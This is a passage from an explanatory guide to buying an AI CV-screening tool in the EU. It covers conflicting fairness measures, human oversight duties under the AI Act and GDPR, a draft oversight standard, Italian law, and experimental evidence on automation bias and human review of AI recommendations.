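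For a buyer, good performance for each group is a better aim than representative data, which is a means to it. The employer need not worry much about each group's exact share of the training data, but it should insist on enough test cases from each group to measure performance. It should set a minimum rate for each group as well as a maximum gap between groups, so that the provider cannot close the gap by lowering performance for the groups the system serves best.

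### Why fairness measures conflict

Agreeing on performance still leaves open which kind. Suppose the tool judges 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the panel's labels show more suitable people in group A than in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
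| Whole shortlist | 310 (31%) | 170 (17%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 77% | 47% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity, which requires it to shortlist the same share of suitable applicants from each group. It also satisfies equalised odds, which adds the same requirement for unsuitable applicants. It fails demographic parity, which requires it to shortlist the same share of all applicants from each group, and predictive parity, which requires the same share of shortlisted applicants to be suitable in each group. A recruiter who learns that fewer than half of the shortlisted applicants from group B are suitable may start to distrust them all.

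Better engineering would not remove the conflict. If $b$ is the share of suitable people in a group, $t$ the share of them that the tool finds, and $f$ the share of unsuitable people it shortlists, then:

$$\text{suitable share of shortlist} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f(1-b)}$$

If $b$ differs between groups but $t$ and $f$ do not, the share of shortlisted people who are suitable must also differ, unless the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person. To raise that share from 47% to 77% in group B while still shortlisting 80 suitable applicants, the tool could shortlist only about 23 of the group's 900 unsuitable ones, or 2.6%, compared with 10% in group A. To equalise the shortlists at 310 each, it would have to include at least 210 unsuitable people from group B. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved general versions of this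 conflict.

A provider that calls its tool "fair" without naming a measure can usually find one that the tool passes. The employer should ask for the counts in the table and use them to calculate all of the measures. For a screening tool, equal opportunity deserves the most weight, because the main harm is the rejection of suitable people. Demographic parity is more useful as a warning than as a target, and the employer can check it every month because it can be calculated without judging who is suitable.

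An alarm should prompt a check of the labels, because the conflict depends on group B really having fewer suitable people. The panel may have undervalued foreign degrees, for example, and a second panel might find 200 suitable applicants in group B instead of 100. If the tool had shortlisted only 20 of the additional 100, it would have found 100 of the 200, and the share of suitable group B applicants it found would fall from 80% to 50%.

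## What meaningful human control requires

In its risk management file, the invented provider calls wrongful rejection an acceptable risk because it assumes that recruiters catch 90% of the tool's wrong recommendations. Whether they can depends partly on the product and partly on the employer. Article 14 of the AI Act, which Eduverse reproduces as amended in July 2026, deals mainly with the product. The provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

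The Act uses the word "effective". "Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and data protection authorities also write of "meaningful" involvement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two words as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes them slightly in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), calling oversight meaningful if the person actively improves decisions instead of performing a formality, and effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, because a review that could never change a result is neither meaningful nor effective.

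### The five abilities

Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. Recruiters who review one CV at a time cannot see patterns across applicants. If a new version starts to reject 90% of shop applicants instead of 75%, each rejection may still look plausible. The CV tool therefore needs a screen that shows totals by week and type of job, and the provider must tell recruiters about known faults, such as the misreading of two-column CVs.

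Overseers must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A banner with the words "please review carefully" might satisfy this requirement read alone, but the article also requires oversight to be effective, so a buyer can expect more. For instance, the tool could hide its recommendation until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. Sterz and colleagues discuss this design and another that makes people think about a case for a while before deciding. The second seems to weaken the influence of the machine's suggestion somewhat, though users like such systems less. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article singles out one bias when exhaustion and low motivation do similar damage.

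Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "32" beside an applicant's name, the recruiter needs to know whether this means a 32% chance of being suitable or a position on some arbitrary scale. Article 14(4) does not mention the input, which Sterz and colleagues consider a gap. For example, a recruiter can understand why the CV tool rejects someone with half a work history, but not know that the other half was lost in conversion. The screen should show the original CV next to the text that the tool read.

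Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter disregards a recommendation by judging the CV alone, overrides it by moving a rejected applicant to the shortlist, and reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already gone out. Reversal is the hardest, because somebody else may already have the job. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but overriding it requires a form with six fields, the product allows disagreement but discourages it.

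Finally, they must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Which state is safe depends on the use. A surgical robot that freezes in the middle of a cut may be more dangerous than one that first withdraws its instrument. The CV tool is in a safe state if applications wait for a person to review them. But if the employer's recruitment software refuses every applicant who has no recommendation after 30 days, stopping the tool would lead to the rejection of everyone still waiting.

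### What the provider builds in and what it leaves to the employer

Under Article 14(3), the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The provider has to work out both kinds before the sale. An instruction such as "Customers should ensure adequate review" does not identify a measure. A usable instruction would require a recruiter who knows the job to read the original CV of every applicant recommended for rejection, at no more than 60 a day. At four minutes each, the 15,000 rejections would occupy one recruiter for four hours of every working day, and the employer could budget for that before signing.

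The article allows "either one or both" kinds of measure, so a provider might try to leave oversight entirely to the employer. This should fail if the tool has no override function, because the article requires the design itself to make oversight possible, and Article 9 puts design before instructions.

Some conditions for meaningful control can only come from the employer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift and a right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also says an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly, but it gives no number for "frequent". The CV tool would need only about three corrections a day among sixty rejections, but each one is a suitable applicant who would otherwise be turned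 down.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as station cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, and the system's logs must identify them. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

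Most of the benefit of a second check depends on the two checkers working separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and copies it, the figure stays at one in ten. The two-checker rule does not apply to hiring. An employer could adopt it voluntarily, but a second reader for all 15,000 rejections would take another 1,000 hours a year.

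### Four roles with the same name

Sales material may use "human oversight" for any of these arrangements:

| Role | What the person does with the CV tool | What the person can catch | If the person is away for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Decides on each applicant before any letter goes out | Any wrong rejection, given enough time | No refusals go out |
| Supervisor | Watches totals while the tool sends refusals, and can stop it | A sudden change, but rarely a single mistake | Refusals continue unwatched |
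| Complaints reviewer | Looks again at refusals that applicants challenge | Mistakes that somebody notices and reports | Complaints wait |
| Signatory | Lends a name to the tool's decisions | Nothing | A colleague's name appears instead |

Providers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but they do not use these labels reliably, so it is better to ask them the question in the last column than to ask which label applies.

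A complaints reviewer helps people who complain but does little for anyone else. If one in fifty of the 800 wrongly rejected applicants objected, the reviewer would see 16 cases and miss the other 784. Having a signatory can be worse than having nobody, because the signatory attracts blame without providing protection. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

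### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a recruiter sees each applicant's original CV as well as the AI system's recommendation, knows the jobs, and has four minutes per applicant. The recruiter may shortlist anyone, faces no penalty for disagreeing with the system, and decides before any letter goes out. This recruiter controls the outcome, even if some mistakes get through. The employer can test its own arrangements by removing these conditions one by one.

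A recruiter who sees the tool's summary but not the original CV can check only whether the recommendation follows from the summary. For the applicant with the two-column CV it does, so the recruiter cannot catch the tool's reading error. An explanation such as "two years' experience, four required" would make matters worse, because it gives the recruiter a reason to feel confident. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look legitimate.

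People who lack competence can still exercise some control. For example, an agency worker who does not know a particular German vocational certificate can notice that half of an applicant's work history is missing, but cannot tell that the certificate makes the applicant suitable.

Meaningful control also requires enough time. If the employer allows an hour a day for 60 rejections, each gets one minute, which is enough to spot a garbled text but hardly enough to weigh an unusual career. No regulator has set a minimum, and a single figure would make little sense because some decisions take longer than others. The EDPS observes that confirming that a photograph shows a driver takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

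If recruiters must ask the head of personnel to overturn a recommendation, control moves to the head of personnel, provided they read the CV. If the head of personnel always refuses, no human has control. Poland's employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the category. According to the EDPS, however, some local managers discouraged or even forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and advisers also had too many cases and no clear guidance on when to intervene.

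An employer can discourage disagreement without punishing anyone. Suppose it sets a target that recruiters should override no more than 2% of recommended rejections, which allows 300 overrides a year. Even if recruiters recognised all 800 mistakes, they would have to leave 500 suitable applicants rejected to meet the target, five times the limit in the provider's file. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management's targets rewarded the number they issued. Requiring written reports on overrides can also discourage them, because a recruiter who expects to struggle with the explanation may prefer to agree. Employers do need records of overrides, so it is fairer to ask recruiters to explain a sample of the recommendations they accept too.

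Lastly, the refusal letters might go out at midnight whatever the recruiter has decided. The recruiter can still click a button, and the software still records the click, but the click changes nothing for the applicant. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option".

They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. In the invented purchase, the provider's own file sets the level, since recruiters must catch at least 700 of the 800 wrong recommendations. Experiments would have to show whether people can do this even under good conditions.

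### Two philosophical accounts

Philosophers disagree about whether humans must control the machine's behaviour as a whole or the particular decision in front of a particular person. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take the first view and set two conditions. The first is tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second is tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

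Sterz and colleagues instead ask whether an individual overseer is effective, and require four things:

- causal power, meaning the person can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning the person knows enough about the situation and what to do about it;
- self-control, meaning the person can choose an action and follow through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning the person wants to reduce the risk.

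The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so in their formula effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Both accounts borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who analysed responsibility in terms of the control people have over their own actions.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions if the employer lets the tool send refusals without any review. Suppose the tool judges suitability well, and a head of personnel who understands its limits chose the cut-off and answers for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could regard this as meaningful human control. On the other account, no one is an effective overseer of any single refusal, because nobody learns of it in time to prevent it. In the opposite case, a diligent recruiter reviews the output of a tool that reacts to the layout of a CV. The recruiter may be an effective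 overseer, but the tool responds to the wrong reasons, and the process as a whole depends on the recruiter to correct its errors.

Tracking is hard to apply because people's reasons conflict. The employer wants fewer CVs to read, while applicants want somebody to read theirs, and the phrase "relevant moral reasons" does not specify how much weight each should get. Fitting intentions are hard to document, and Article 14 has little that corresponds to them. In a hiring example from Sterz and colleagues, a manager must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, and these aims conflict if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying. Reading only recommended rejections all morning is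 unlikely to be satisfying.

The four conditions are more useful to a buyer because each gives the buyer something to check, such as the override function or the workload. But tracking still matters, because even the best overseer can't make a poor tool acceptable.

### Token reviewers and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 14 concerns what a product makes possible, while Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, concerns what the employer does. Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and the recitals mention online recruitment without human intervention. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Because the article covers only solely automated decisions, an employer that wants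 to avoid it has an incentive to put a recruiter at the end of the process.

Under the data protection authorities' joint guidelines, finalised in 2018, a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats "solely automated" as meaning without meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's final guidance of July 2025 calls for reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A recruiter could do this by reading cover letters, which the CV tool ignores.

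The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to a bank. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the agency appeared only to prepare the bank's decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The Court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it first, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

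The judgment could apply to the CV tool, though it does not define "strongly". Recruiters' rate of agreement with the tool is a poor guide to how strongly they rely on it. The tool is right about 14,200 of its 15,000 recommended rejections, so recruiters who reviewed them perfectly would still agree 95% of the time. Recruiters who overrode some recommendations at random could have the same rate. At 99.9%, however, they would override only 15 recommendations a year and so catch at most 15 of the 800 mistakes. If the recommendation counts as the decision, it is unclear whether the provider or the employer is responsible for it when the provider only processes CVs on the employer's instructions.

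The employer might then rely on the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, a business with tens of thousands of applications for one popular post may need automatic sifting. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year across all its vacancies would find that need harder to argue, because one person could read them all in about 1,330 hours.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken the objection that somebody could have read the CVs. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on the wider reform of data rules on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations would have to wait for the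 European Parliament to agree its own position. Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand until those negotiations conclude.

### Italy's criminal offence

Italy has made some failures of oversight a crime. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September, added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the offences. People who design, train, produce or market a high-risk system and omit technical security or human oversight measures face one to five years in prison if this endangers life or safety. The penalty is lower for gross negligence. Professional users, such as employers, commit the offence only if they omit oversight intentionally. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years, and the penalties are higher if the danger is to state security. Companies can also face fines and a ban on public contracts.

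Prosecutors would need to show a danger but not an accident, as in the example of a traffic-light control system in Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The need to show danger still excludes most office software. Rinaldini's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a commentary that predates publication of the final text, notes that a company that filters job applications may be using a high-risk system, but that a concrete danger to life or safety remains necessary. Wrongly rejecting an accountant creates no such danger, but shortlisting an unqualified crane operator might. Prosecutors would still have to connect that danger to the missing oversight.

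Rinaldini also worries that courts could stretch gross negligence into liability without fault, because even careful firms cannot foresee everything a complex system will do. Article 14 will not bind providers of hiring tools until December 2027, so until then an Italian court may have to decide which oversight measures were necessary without a duty in force under the AI Act to rely on.

A second decree, number 179 of 7 October 2026, matters more to employers. According to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026), a person must take part in final decisions on hiring, discipline and dismissal, and the worker cannot waive this by consent. But the decree does not treat searching for and selecting candidates as final decisions, even when they exclude someone from the next stage. An Italian employer could therefore let the CV tool turn down 15,000 applicants a year without breaching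 this rule. The employer might still breach the GDPR, which takes precedence over national law, because the SCHUFA judgment rejected a similar division between preparing a decision and making it.

### The draft standard on oversight

Human oversight has its own draft European standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, says it published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Like the other drafts, it does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

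The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) ties oversight to risk management. The provider identifies risk scenarios and a reaction timeframe, then selects and documents the measures. There are clauses on overload and conflict, on reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts measures into three categories, which might look like this for the CV tool:

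| Category in the draft | Possible measure for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A panel rereads a random sample of refusals every quarter |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The tool warns that it may have misread a CV, and a recruiter opens the original |
| Continuous monitoring | Somebody watches the rejection rate for each type of job and can halt the tool |

The draft has separate clauses on measures that the provider leaves to deployers, with conditions for using them and limits on the residual risk. These clauses are directly relevant to the invented file, which leaves nearly all the risk of wrongful rejection to the employer's recruiters. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. For biometric identification, it covers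 technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed matches and the independence of the two reviewers.

### Reviews that take 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna reviewed certain claims. A program checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive services and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

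The doctors had the competence and formal authority to decide differently, but they lacked time and information. That alone meant they were signing decisions without approving them in any meaningful sense. At the same speed, recruiters at the fictional employer could sign off a year's rejections in five hours.

An insurer can reasonably defend using a list of mismatched claim codes and diagnoses to refuse claims. If a code plainly does not match the diagnosis, a doctor may add nothing by looking longer, and the people who wrote the list have already applied medical judgement to the whole class of cases. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this could even count as control. But the list cannot account for a patient whose unusual condition justified the test. An insurer that is confident in its list should also call the refusals automatic, so that patients know no doctor has considered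 their case.

Cigna's program applied fixed rules, so it might not count as an AI system under the AI Act, whose recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Article 14 would then not apply. Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction, so a European buyer should ask how a tool's decisions get reviewed even if the provider can show that the tool contains no AI.

The same problem is harder to see with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. They can now gather the documents for an insurance claim, assess it and draft the decision. According to DLA Piper's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), the use of agents for claims depends on whether the person who signs off has the authority and information to override the system.

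### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Suppose the employer replaces the CV tool with an agent that reads applications, decides on them, writes to the applicants and updates the records. After a recruitment fair, it works through 2,000 applications in ten minutes. A recruiter notices something odd after three minutes, takes two more to be sure, and presses the stop button. The button works, but the agent has already processed 1,000 applications and, at the usual refusal rate, rejected 750 people.

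Watching an automated system more closely would not help much. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an impossible task, because a person cannot follow the machine's steps as it takes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

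Control requires limits on what the agent can do before a person has time to react. The simplest is to delay the agent's actions without slowing its analysis. If the system holds every refusal letter for 24 hours, the recruiter who needed five minutes has enough time, and stopping the agent also stops the letters still on hold. The provider can also cap refusals per hour or have the system halt automatically when the rejection rate leaves its normal range. An OECD report of September 2026, based on interviews with 25 organisations and summarised by Mondaq, found that none gave its agents unrestricted autonomy. Most required human approval for high-impact actions such as payments or deleting data.

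Approval stops working as a control when an agent asks for it 300 times a day, because the approver will start signing without checking. One way to reduce the number of requests is to send people only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method for this, conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses. In some tasks this made people and machine together more accurate. For the CV tool, though, a 95% guarantee allows the set to miss the right answer in 1,000 of 20,000 applications, and no recruiter would see those where the set held only the wrong answer. Because the guarantee is an average over all applicants, all 1,000 could be suitable people.

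Some systems must act before a person can intervene. A car that brakes to avoid a pedestrian cannot wait for approval, and software that blocks an attack on a network may have less than a second. People control these systems by setting and testing limits beforehand and examining what happened afterwards. The draft standard's clause on infeasible real-time intervention seems intended for such systems. A provider of hiring software should not be able to rely on it, because no applicant needs a refusal within seconds. If the provider's agent sends refusals too fast for anyone to intervene, the provider chose that speed and can change it.

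## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The invented provider's file relies on a common argument: the tool makes mistakes, but a recruiter reviews its recommendations, so the result is safe. The argument needs four premises:

1. Reviewers notice the system's errors.
2. They act on what they notice.
3. They do not replace right outputs with wrong ones.
4. Their own bias is no worse than the system's.

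Researchers have tested all four, often on doctors, because later tests or an expert panel can settle who was right.

The employer can estimate how many of the tool's errors its recruiters will catch before it looks at any experiment. A panel that reread the provider's first test set found that recruiters working without the tool had invited 1,600 of the 2,000 suitable applicants, or 80%. If the employer's recruiters are equally good and read every rejected CV without being influenced by the tool's decision, they should catch about 640 of its 800 mistakes. That would leave 160 suitable applicants rejected, well above the provider's limit of 100. To catch 90%, recruiters would have to judge CVs more accurately during review than they do in normal recruitment. Reading more slowly might achieve this, but the provider would have to show that it does.

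### Noticing an error and acting on it

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

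In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in brain arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table gives the results by the readers' experience, with the mammography figures from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

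| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans called unremarkable, no AI | Harmless scans called unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped readers in both experiments, but it fully protected them only in the smaller one, where each percentage is based on 30 readings. If recruiters corrected the CV tool as often as the most experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion, 436 of the 800 wrongly rejected applicants would stay rejected.

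That figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The AI in the mammography experiment was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases, whereas about 5% of the CV tool's rejections are wrong. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the roughly 80% in the first column includes any help they got from the correct suggestions.

Neither experiment shows whether readers overlooked the error or saw it and deferred to the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer by comparing medical experts' initial estimates with their answers after AI advice. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38.

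The reported rate of automation bias is 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anybody, so the share of wrong advice that experts accepted must be higher.

Correcting an error also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so meant extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An override form with six fields would probably discourage recruiters from correcting errors too.

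### Overruling the system when it is right

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the invented purchase. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Before that, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire for the adding task or to lend to. The professionals knew each person's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they chose well. About a third decided alone, about a third had advice from a "generic" AI that took sex and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that left both out.

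The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI graded one person far above the other, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. With the generic AI, they hired people who solved 59.9 sums on average, hardly more than the 59.1 for those who chose alone. Following the AI would have raised the average to 64.8. Lenders with the generic AI got back 109.8 points on average and would have got 119.8 by following it. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

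The AI's lead may be partly artificial, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people the professionals were judging and kept no separate test set. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment. The task was also unfamiliar to the professionals, who did no better than chance on their own. Recruiters who know the job they are filling should have more to contribute.

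*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on many kinds of task. Its effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Results were worst when people had to choose between fixed options, as they do in shortlisting.

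Two tasks from one of these experiments, with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants, make the pattern easier to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at recognising birds also seem to have known when to distrust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one could not judge the AI's answers either, and they changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

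Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small samples checked by hand, so individual entries may be wrong. Still, the agreement with the earlier analysis is notable because the two share almost no studies.

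Doctors using a language model can also perform worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

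The CV tool's risk file counts the tool's wrong rejections that recruiters fail to catch, but it omits good applicants whom the tool shortlists and recruiters might then turn down. If recruiters wrongly rejected one in ten of the 3,200 suitable people on the shortlist, the employer would lose another 320, four times the residual risk in the file.

### Whose bias is worse

Gaudeul and colleagues warned the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but its advice was as influential as the fair AI's.

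Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but it did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices against Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. The shorter paper reports that it produced discrimination against them, while one passage of the full report says only that it reduced the existing bias against men. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, so a reviewer's bias added to any bias from the AI.

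Deference was much stronger in an American experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people chose applicants of different races at equal rates without AI, but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. Reviewers did not reliably filter out the bias in either experiment.

Reviewers can also add bias to a system's output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

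### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 5% of a hiring system's rejections are wrong, a recruiter who approves every rejection is right 95% of the time and never hears from the applicants who were wrongly rejected.

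People are also more likely to skip independent checks when they are mentally overloaded, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In the tissue experiment, time pressure left the rate of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting estimates less accurate.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A recruiter who reads "reject" before the CV may look for reasons to reject. Green describes a subtler effect in simulated court decisions, where a risk score made judges, law students and laypeople give more weight to risk than to other considerations. People often don't notice that they are affected.

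Reviewers' skills can also fade when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using AI in some colonoscopies, they detected precancerous growths in 22% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Recruiters who stop reading CVs in full could lose skill in the same way.

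Providers' preferred remedy is explanations, but the evidence on them is mixed. Explanations can raise trust in wrong advice, and Green cites a study in which this happened even when the explanation was unrelated to how the algorithm worked. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Recruiters can easily check the CV tool's reasons only if they see the original CV beside those reasons.

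### Evidence in favour of reviewers

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies with such experts and tasks found much weaker bias. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants.

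Reviewers have caught errors in real use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green, a critic of such systems, acknowledges a study showing that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

The right comparison also depends on what the law allows. If an employer may not let the tool decide alone, how much it improves recruiters' decisions matters more than whether it would do better without them. That improvement depends on the advice being right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

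### Designs that helped, and where they failed

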